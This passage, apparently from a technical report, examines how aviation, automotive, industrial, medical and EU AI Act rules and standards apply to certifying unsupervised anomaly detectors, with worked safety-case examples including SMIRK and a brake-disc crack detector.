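The filter helped with three types of damage and raised the overall figure, but it removed part of the evidence for breakdown, the type the detector had found most easily. If breakdown is the most dangerous type, the detector without the filter is the better choice.

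## What certification rules and standards require

None of the main rules and standards for aviation, cars, industrial equipment or medical devices specifies a test to prove what an unsupervised detector responds to, or a passing score for such a test. The checks described so far could supply evidence that several of these rules and standards call for. European aviation guidance also limits how critical an unsupervised detector's job may be.

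The documents differ in legal force. Laws are binding, while draft rules only show what the law may become. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but applicants can propose an alternative if they can justify it.

| Document | Field | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Many products and uses in the EU | Binding law | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties starting later |
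| Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Medical devices in the EU | Binding law | Applies since May 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machines sold in the EU | Binding law | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation in the EU | Draft rule | Comments closed in March 2026, and a reply was still due in September |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Aviation in the EU | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
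| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Aviation in the EU | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026, still "proposed" |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Voluntary standard | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Cars | Voluntary standard | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars | Voluntary specification | Published in December 2024 |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | Voluntary standard | Second edition published in 2010 |
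| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety systems | Technical report without requirements | Published in January 2024 |

### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers of conventional aviation software write down requirements, break them into smaller ones and trace every piece of code back to one of them. Training a model does not produce these links between requirements and code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, a standard check on testing, also stops working, because almost any input exercises an entire neural network and a single test can reach 100% coverage.

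The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to use learning assurance instead. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, EASA defines this as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component has to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data it has not seen (generalisation), and keep working when conditions vary (robustness).

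Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply it to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report that EASA had handled several early applications this way and that the first approvals were due by the end of 2025.

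The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on the component's assurance level. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D or below. At level D, a failure would normally have only minor effects. Pai's No Entry sign detector, whose failure counted as minor, would be a typical level D function.

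EASA's reason is that some methods of showing compliance are even less mature for unsupervised learning. Its example is the generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on development data. This bound is especially hard to give for the miss rate, which a team cannot measure on normal data.

In Issue 02, EASA also asks for a detailed statement of operating conditions. It uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the learned component. For the landing system described earlier, the operational domain might be limited to clear daylight, while the ODD would give the permitted range of image brightness. A team can use its list of nuisance factors to define the ODD, since each limit on lighting, noise or blur is also one of its limits.

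### The explainability objectives

EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots and other end users from explanations for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-08 concern the second group. The last column gives examples of what a team could supply for an unsupervised detector.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for a detector |
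|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developers, EASA's assessors, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs explanations for | Finding out whether image noise raises the score |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | An attribution method with its settings and background data |
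| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence with the output | A tested estimate of how often such verdicts are wrong |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Checks on brightness, blur and noise |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | Checks on the alarm rate and on planted faults |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified limits | A warning when too many scores lie near the threshold |
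| EXP-08 | Record the results of these three kinds of monitoring | A log that investigators can read |

EXP-02 comes closest to calling for evidence of what the model's decisions are based on. EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias in the trained or deployed model, and showing that there are no unintended behaviours.

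Residual bias would include a Clever Hans effect, since a detector whose score depends mostly on camera noise is still biased toward noisy images after training. The audit and single-factor tests described earlier are suitable evidence.

Showing that unintended behaviours are absent is much harder because, as Adebayo and colleagues found, explanations are poor at exposing cues that nobody suspects. A team can report which cues it tested, how strong an effect it could have detected, and how often its engineers found a deliberately hidden cue, but this supports only a limited claim about those cues and test conditions. An applicant cannot use explanations to show that unintended behaviours are completely absent.

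EASA lists methods under EXP-03 only as illustrations, and they are for convolutional neural networks, the usual networks for images. Some explain the model as a whole, for instance by finding the inputs that most strongly activate it. Others, such as saliency maps (also called heatmaps), explain a single output. EASA refers readers to a project on neural networks that it ran with the company Daedalean from 2020 to 2021. Because the methods are for neural networks, the list is of little help to someone who has to explain an Isolation Forest.

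The development objectives do not require the explanation to be faithful. A team could document a saliency method that produces almost the same heatmap for an untrained network as for the trained one, and still appear to satisfy EXP-03. Faithfulness tests would help detect such methods, and EASA's definition of explainability is a reason to include them because it requires reliable information. EASA also lists validity as an attribute that explanations for end users should have.

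If a company moves an approved model to a new computing platform, EASA generally lets it reuse its earlier evidence for training and for the choice of explanation methods, but the implementation objectives apply again. These need care because a change in image preparation alone can sharply raise the miss rate, as it did in the resizing experiment. EASA counts the software that prepares the input as part of the learned component, so a new version of the resizing software should be tested on the known failure cases.

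### A detector as the function or as the monitor

An unsupervised detector can enter certification in two ways. It may be the function that an applicant wants approved, such as software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, or the monitor that EXP-05 calls for, which checks the inputs to another network.

An unsupervised detector that serves as the function itself must meet the objectives and cannot go above level D, while the level of one used as a monitor depends on what happens if it fails. EASA also says that developers should not assign a lower level to items within a learned component. Read literally, this would rule out an unsupervised detector as a built-in monitor for a level C network, because the detector would also need level C. An applicant could instead use fixed limits in conventional code, such as brightness limits, or, if EASA agrees, put the detector outside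 the component and argue for its level separately.

EXP-05 calls for monitoring the distribution of inputs as well as their range, and the distribution can change while every input stays within range. Suppose the landing system accepts brightness values from 20 to 200, and its training images were spread evenly across that range. If all the images in one winter month are within range but 90% fall between 20 and 40, checking each image separately would raise no alarm, so the monitor also has to compare batches of images.

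EXP-05 covers only whether inputs stay within the ODD, so meeting it does not prove that the monitor catches errors. In the landing study by Dario and colleagues, the monitor that checked images for unusual brightness and similar properties did little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor based on the network's last layer, which is closer to what EXP-07 describes, did better. An applicant should therefore also report how many errors each monitor catches.

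Detectors can also serve as tools on the ground. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, if a safety-related activity relies on the output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Suppose a maintenance company uses a detector to screen photographs of engine blades, and an inspector examines only the blades it flags. A cracked blade that the detector fails to flag would pass without inspection, so checking the alarms alone should not exempt the tool from qualification.

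### The European rules in draft

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft rules on AI. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which aviation law must take into account under Article 108. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

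120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a site about drone rules, describes the main demands:

- The organisation classifies each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact, and estimates how likely it is.
- The hazard and its likelihood determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6.
- The organisation documents how it meets the technical requirements, including its risk assessment and human oversight.
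- The system gives its operators explanations they can use.

The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. The second exclusion applies to detectors that automatically update their model of normal data. A detector that learns from each day's images could gradually come to accept a slowly developing fault, and nobody would have tested the version in use. A team could instead retrain the detector offline, repeat its tests and release the result as a new version.

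Including unsupervised learning in the scope does not by itself lift the level D limit in Issue 02. An applicant planning a more critical use would have to raise this with EASA.

EASA's AI rules are still some way from taking effect. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The first proposal sets a general framework, and a second will adapt it to individual parts of aviation. According to EASA's plan, the affected rules include those on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone airspace.

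EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and advanced automation, which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. EASA did not mention any change for unsupervised learning in the announcement. On 5 December 2026, EASA's download page still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3", so Issue 02 remains the latest final version.

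Two of the new ideas could matter for detectors. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, reports that a system that clearly makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in the background to gather evidence without influencing anything. For a detector, these would give a realistic false alarm rate, but they would give a miss rate only if another inspection found the faults that the detector missed.

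### ED-324/ARP6983 and the American approach

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing one for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could both accept it, as they already accept a shared standard for conventional software.

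The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will be of little use to someone certifying an unsupervised detector. It covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, up to level C for aircraft, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It also leaves out human factors and information security. A second edition will add more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

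The schedule has also slipped. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the presentation listed June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

A team could still borrow from the standard's process for managing data and verifying models, but it could not claim that the standard covers its unsupervised detector. It would also have to make up for the missing labels with the three lists described earlier and a labelled set of known failure cases.

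The FAA has begun with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a project at Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. A small neural network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. Collins chose this level D function as a low-risk trial. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would be enough.

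The FAA has also listed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its ODD.
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative measure of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
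- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Sensitivity is the most useful of these for finding out whether a detector responds for the wrong reasons, because an engineer can measure it for each nuisance factor. The definition of behaviour is less helpful because it counts an output as unintended if the input lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). A detector that finds scratches by responding to camera noise would therefore show no unintended behaviour as long as the camera stayed within its permitted conditions. Measuring precision requires labelled cases, since unlabelled training data contain no expected outputs.

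### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of the binding laws. Its definition of an AI system does not require labeled training data, so it can cover an unsupervised detector. Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a detector is high-risk depends on its use.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. Many medical devices and some machines fall into this group. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A detector that watches for dangerous pressure in a water network could qualify. But the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which may exempt some detectors of attacks on industrial plants, such as those Fung and colleagues studied.

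The camera in the brake disc factory is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it inspects discs but is not a component of the disc or the car. The manufacturer is still responsible for selling safe discs.

For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 set the main duties. These are the ones that bear most directly on a detector:

- **Risk management and testing (Article 9).** The provider tests the system against measures and thresholds that it set in advance.
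- **Data (Article 10).** The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases that could affect health and safety.
- **Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12).** The provider describes the system's general logic and main design choices, and the system records events automatically.
- **Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14).** Users must be able to interpret the output, and the people in charge must be able to override it and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
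- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** Both must be appropriate to the purpose, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

These duties give a team good reasons to investigate what a detector bases its decisions on, but they do not require an attribution or limit the miss rate. A provider could describe how PatchCore computes its score, which is part of its general logic, without knowing whether a particular defect's score comes from the defect itself. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover the infrastructure uses just mentioned.

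Who assesses compliance also varies. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own system. For medical devices and machines that already need an outside assessment, the same body checks the AI requirements as part of that process. For aviation and cars, lawmakers instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for each sector, as in NPA 2025-07.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Because the dates may have changed, a provider should plan from the current consolidated text of the Act and not from an older summary.

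### Cars

Carmakers use three main standards for the safety of electronic systems. One of them, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a pedestrian because it learned the wrong thing may not be malfunctioning in this sense, since its hardware and software are working as designed.

ISO 21448 covers this case as "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of Patel and Jung's LiDAR study. The standard calls for manufacturers to find weaknesses in the function and the conditions that trigger them. A Clever Hans effect fits this scheme. If a vehicle's camera monitor relies on sensor noise, that reliance is the weakness, and a new noise-reducing camera is the triggering condition.

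The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. It aims to make the known hazards acceptably safe and to reduce the unknown ones. Known failure cases help with the first aim, and searching for unsuspected cues helps with the second, although nobody can show that the search is complete. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and must justify them.

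ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers an AI component's safety requirements, data, testing and use on the road, and calls for a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable (the next section explains such safety cases). It does not exclude unsupervised learning. Explanations can serve as evidence in the argument, but the document does not prescribe an attribution method or a minimum faithfulness score.

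Both documents cover systems in the vehicle, so they would apply to a detector that checks a driverless car's camera images. The factory's disc inspection would come under the manufacturer's quality system. Neither document is law. A carmaker's own assessors or an outside firm judge whether the carmaker has followed them, while a government approval authority decides under separate rules whether the vehicle may go on sale.

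### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and many standards for particular kinds of equipment build on it. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits on the probability of failing when needed are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
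|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

If these figures could be treated as miss rates, then by the earlier formula, 299 independent fault cases without a miss would rule out a miss rate of 1% or more, the upper limit for SIL 2. The SIL 3 limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 cases. An annex to the standard uses similar arithmetic for older software with a long record of use, provided that the record reflects the demands of the new use.

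However, passing such a test would not give a detector a SIL. The figures for a new safety function mainly concern random hardware failures. The standard treats software errors as systematic, because the same input produces the same error every time, and prescribes development practices to control them. A detector's misses are also systematic, but those practices are meant for logic written by engineers. The 2010 edition barely mentions AI. Its best-known reference, in a table of software techniques, advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

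ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. It also considers how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety.

A team would probably have to argue that a fixed nearest-neighbour detector belongs in Class II. Its simple formula might suggest Class I, but its behaviour also depends on the stored images, and nobody wrote a requirement for each of them. The team would probably also have to show which additional tests make up for the missing requirements. It could reduce what it has to prove about the detector by adding a conventional safeguard, such as a light curtain that stops a machine when someone reaches in.

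TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements for a company to comply with. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440. Its first part is meant to set requirements, and the other parts are meant to give guidance and examples. A buyer would need to check the publication status of TS 22440 before putting it in a contract.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, a binding law due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment for certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It may be unclear whether a detector that the supplier freezes before delivery counts as "self-evolving", so the supplier should settle this with the assessment body early.

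### Medical devices

A detector that learns from healthy scans and flags unusual ones is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably for its intended use and manufacturers to manage its risks. The regulation does not distinguish between supervised and unsupervised learning. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

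The manufacturer has to present clinical evidence, but the regulation does not say how to test whether a detector responds to disease or to something else in the image. An assessor might ask which it is, given the X-ray network that relied partly on printed text. The manufacturer could remove the text from some scans and add it to others, then report how many verdicts change. This would be stronger evidence than heatmaps that highlight the lungs.

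In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether most such devices can go on sale. It reviews the intended use and the test results, but has no general pass criterion for what a detector bases its decisions on. Manufacturers can submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. If the agency authorises the plan and they follow the agreed tests, they can make those changes without a new application. For an unsupervised detector, the plan should include checks on the threshold and on known nuisance factors, since retraining can change both the scores and the reasons for them.

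### The same questions for each document

| Document | Covers unsupervised learning? | Requires evidence about the decision basis? | Names a method or pass mark? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | Yes, at level D | Yes, through EXP-02 and EXP-03 | Example methods, no pass mark | EASA |
| NPA 2025-07 (draft) | Yes | Explanations for operators | Hazard and assurance levels, but no reported pass mark for explanations | Aviation authorities |
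| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Not in the first edition | Mainly evidence about development | Objectives that vary with the safety effect | Aviation authorities that accept it |
| FAA project approach | Case by case | Partly, through sensitivity and behaviour | Six characteristics, with values agreed per project | FAA |
| AI Act | Yes | Partly, through documentation and interpretable output | No, the provider sets the thresholds | The provider or an outside body |
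| ISO 21448 | Not excluded | Indirectly, through causes of hazards | No, the manufacturer sets the criteria | The manufacturer and its assessors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not excluded | Indirectly, through the safety argument | No | The manufacturer and its assessors |
| IEC 61508 | Not addressed | No | Failure limits, but no test for learned models | An assessor, more independent at higher levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Not excluded | Discusses it without requiring it | No | Nobody, since it sets no requirements |
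| EU medical device law | Yes | Not explicitly | No | Usually a notified body |
| US medical device rules | Yes | Not explicitly | No general pass mark | Food and Drug Administration |

As the table shows, a supplier can truthfully say that its detector follows one of these documents even if nobody has checked what the detector responds to. Buyers should ask which objective the supplier met, what evidence supports that, and who reviewed the evidence.

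### Objectives without methods

Developers complain that regulators tell them what to achieve but not how. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. They are mainly concerned with how to turn the operating conditions of a whole system into an operational design domain (ODD) for its learned component.

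Werner and colleagues propose a series of steps and a table format for defining an operational design domain (ODD). They tried them on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of instructions for pilots. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. But the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives, and Werner and colleagues say it is not enough for a complete assurance case. It also does not cover objectives EXP-01 to EXP-08, so it leaves open how to prove what a detector bases its decisions on.

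Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324, the draft industry standard, emphasises the development process over the finished product. This concern is reasonable for unsupervised detectors, because a team could document its data, training and reviews perfectly and still produce a detector that relies on camera noise. A good process makes such an error less likely, but only tests on the finished detector can show whether it is present.

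Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that if EASA and the FAA require different evidence, companies will have to certify the same product twice, which may make some safety improvements too expensive. They recommend joint trial projects and more detailed interim guidance for common uses.

One reason regulators leave the methods open is that the science is unsettled. EASA calls explainability a key area of current research and expects better practices to emerge, which could become new objectives or accepted ways to meet existing ones. It also acknowledges that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of its objectives. According to a document from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, opaque decision-making and a lack of specified behaviour make it very difficult to analyse the hazards of AI.

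Another reason is that AI systems and their risks vary widely. EASA argues that the evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. A detector that suggests which photographs an inspector should check first needs less evidence than one that decides alone which parts to reject.

The test results described earlier support the regulators' choice not to name a specific explanation method. Buck and colleagues found that one popular method matched the detector's behaviour well on some machines and badly on others. If a regulation had named that method, a company could have followed the law and still received misleading explanations.

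This is a good argument against prescribing an explanation method, but a weaker one against prescribing tests. A regulator could let applicants choose any method and still require them to show that it outperforms randomly chosen regions, that it finds planted causes, and that the detector's miss rate stays within its limit when known nuisance factors change. The applicant would propose thresholds for its intended use, and the regulator would approve them before testing began. EASA's guidance already allows such an agreement, since under it applicants document their methods and the needs those methods serve.

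Until the rules are more specific, a team has to reach this agreement itself. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in certification. For an unsupervised detector, the team should bring its intended assurance level, its lists of faults and nuisance factors, and a test plan with pass marks. If the assessor thinks 299 fault cases are too few, or does not accept simulated cracks, the team can still change the plan before using its only unseen data.

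## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

The rules set no pass mark, so a team has to argue that its evidence is strong enough for the intended use. Safety engineers make this argument in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

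### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its standard elements, which correspond to all but the last row of this table:

| Part | Brake disc example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 1% of all cracked discs, and at most 1% of those with the most dangerous type of crack |
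| Context | The disc models, camera, lamp settings and software version in the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the test results, the decision basis and future conditions |
| Justification | The calculation that turned an acceptable number of cracked discs on the road into a 1% miss rate |
| Assumption | The ring test catches half of the cracks that the detector misses |
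| Evidence | Results on known failure cases and their controls, single-factor tests, the monitoring plan |
| Counter-evidence | An earlier version missed cracks after an update to the resizing software |

The strategy splits the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. For the brake discs, there are three:

- The detector caught enough known cracks in tests.
- It raised those alarms because of the cracks.
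- Conditions in the factory will stay close to the test conditions, or someone will notice when they don't.

Applying past results to future discs depends on the claim about what the detector responds to, because a detector that responds to camera noise may stop working with a new camera.

A safety case should present counter-evidence separately because the people who write it usually want the system approved. For each unfavourable result, the team should explain why it no longer applies or restrict the detector's use to avoid the problem. Paterson and colleagues stress that the argument holds only while the assumptions about its context remain true, so someone has to keep checking that the ring test catches half of the missed cracks.

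### AMLAS and the York review

The University of York's AMLAS method builds the safety case while developers build the learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Work out how the component could contribute to an accident, and give it safety requirements.
2. **Requirements.** Turn these into measurable targets, such as a miss rate for each type of crack.
3. **Data.** Show that the training and test data are good enough to meet the targets.
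4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and settings, and test the model internally.
5. **Verification.** Test it on data that had no influence on its development.
6. **Deployment.** Test it inside the complete system, and plan how the system will respond to its errors.

A problem at any stage may require the team to return to an earlier one. AMLAS also calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, which is a suitable place to record counter-evidence.

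AMLAS focuses on supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate version for systems that learn by trial and error. A team with an unsupervised detector will have to adapt the data stage most. It has to show that its "normal" photographs cover the permitted conditions and contain no cracked discs, and it needs a separate set of labelled faults for testing. The verification stage is a good place to argue a separate claim about what the detector bases its decisions on.

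Hodge and colleagues, two of whom helped write AMLAS, describe how unsupervised detectors fit into this process. They say that someone must approve the safety case before deployment and that the operator must maintain it while the system is in use. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the system will stay safe, as well as evidence that the developers built it properly. They also warn against treating a metric as a guarantee of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. They found little work on verifying out-of-distribution detectors for safety-critical use, so teams have few examples to follow.

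### SMIRK, a published safety case

One of those examples is in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), where Borg, Henriksson and colleagues report what they believe was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains it, says nobody should use it in a real vehicle. The conditions are deliberately easy, with a country road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

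When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image. The car brakes only if the autoencoder accepts it as familiar and the detection breaks none of a few simple rules, such as that pedestrians can't be in the air. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly.

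The safety case relies on the autoencoder to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake suddenly for a harmless object. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, the car does not brake. Borg and colleagues accept this risk partly because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract sudden braking.

To test the claim, they used simple shapes as the unfamiliar objects. They developed the system with three simulated pedestrians and a cylinder, and kept other pedestrians and shapes for testing. Engineers from a different company ran the final verification, with these results:

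| Measure | Network alone | With autoencoder | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder, and together they met both limits. SMIRK also never braked for a shape in the simulated drives.

However, the evidence that the autoencoder rejects unfamiliar objects is narrow. Borg and colleagues report that the pedestrian detector mistook only three new shapes for pedestrians: cones, spheres and pyramids. The autoencoder rejected them all, in hundreds of images, but these are only three kinds of object, and a deer or a plastic bag might give a very different result. Even if the three were a random sample of the kinds of object that might appear on a road, three successes would show with 95% confidence only that the autoencoder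 fails on no more than about 63% of kinds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data severely limits the variety of such examples.

The misses were also unevenly spread across pedestrians, which the 3.2% average does not show. Adding the autoencoder caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of a construction worker, one of three pedestrians in the verification data. If the three appeared equally often, the system missed him in about 9% of his images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. SMIRK's requirements include recognising pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group and showed that the results for them met the limits, but their log of erroneous behaviour does not mention the worker.

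The effect on braking is less clear. SMIRK braked in all four simulated drives with the worker and in four slightly altered repeats, so the misses may fall mostly in images that do not affect the outcome, but eight drives are too few to show this.

The worker example also shows that two requirements conflict. SMIRK has to reject things that do not resemble its training data, but it also has to recognise a worker who was not in that data. An unsupervised detector gets no labels during training, so it cannot learn that unfamiliar clothes are acceptable and an unfamiliar cone is not.

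### Did anyone examine SMIRK's decision basis?

Borg and colleagues reported no test of which image features raise the autoencoder's score. They say SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs", and the safety case contains no attributions for the autoencoder.

They found that when they gave the anomaly detector the whole image, the background dominated the score and the shapes affected it too little, so they switched to the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. They also found that it could not reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians at close range, and switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images, but report no experiment that tests the explanation.

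The rejected shapes differ from pedestrians in many ways, including outline, colour and surface texture. If the autoencoder responds mainly to plain surfaces, it might accept a patterned object and reject a person in plain work clothes. The team could easily test this in a simulator by putting the worker's clothes on a pedestrian from the training data, keeping the pose and position the same, and comparing the scores. It could then give the cone a clothing texture. Until then, the safety case supports the claim only for a few shapes in one simulator, and gives little reason to expect the same results from a real camera.

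### A decision on the brake discs

Suppose the final test of the brake disc detector used 299 cracked discs from many different batches, and the detector missed none. This supports an overall miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But only 29 of those discs had cracks between the bolt holes, the type most likely to make a disc break apart. For that type, the test supports a miss rate of at most about 10%, at the same confidence.

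The overall figure is enough to protect drivers only if the mix of cracks stays the same. About 10 of the factory's 100 cracked discs a year have cracks between the bolt holes. If a damaged mould raised this to 60, a detector that missed 10% of them would pass six, and the ring test would catch three. The other three would reach cars, although the factory accepts only one cracked disc on the road every two years. The claim therefore includes a separate limit for this dangerous type of crack.

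The result is weaker still if the detector may be responding to something other than the cracks. If it also flags the uncracked controls for five of the 29 discs, only 24 detections are proven, and these support a limit of about 12%.

The team has three reasonable decisions:

| Decision | When it is right | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No other check reliably finds cracks between the bolt holes, and the team cannot get more test cases | Keeps its existing inspection |
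| Restrict | A conventional test can cover the area between the bolt holes | Relies on the detector only for other cracks |
| Test more | Engineers can make realistic cracks of this type | Adds 270 unseen cases and approves the detector only if it misses none of the 299 |

The present evidence does not support full approval, because the detector could miss ten times as many of the most dangerous cracks as the factory permits.

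Under restricted use, the 29 discs no longer count, and the other 270 support a limit of 1.1%, slightly above the required 1%. The team therefore needs 29 more discs with other types of crack. The conventional test must also meet the 1% limit for the dangerous type without help from the detector. One candidate is an eddy-current probe, which finds cracks in metal by the way they disturb an electric current.

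Further testing would take about 27 years if the team waited for natural cracks, so they would have to use discs that engineers crack on the test rig. They would first need to check that the detector responds to these cracks as it does to natural ones. If the detector then misses a cracked disc, it fails, unless the team planned in advance for a larger test that allows a miss.

Someone who did not develop the detector should decide whether the evidence supports deployment and record the reasons. Without those reasons, a later manager may see "299 out of 299" and remove the restriction.

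### If nobody can establish the decision basis

Sometimes evaluators cannot verify what a detector responds to, because the supplier will not release enough information or every explanation method fails its faithfulness tests. Good performance in testing may still justify some uses, provided that safety does not depend on the detector responding to the intended features.

Hawkins and colleagues note that **a backup without machine learning** can reduce how much a team has to prove about the learned component. The backup should not share the detector's weaknesses. Camera noise does not affect an eddy-current probe, for example, but a second neural network trained on the same photographs could miss the same discs. As with the ring test, the probe has to work on the cracks that the detector misses, and a team cannot measure this if the detector missed none in testing. The cautious choice is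 to require the backup to meet the limit on its own.
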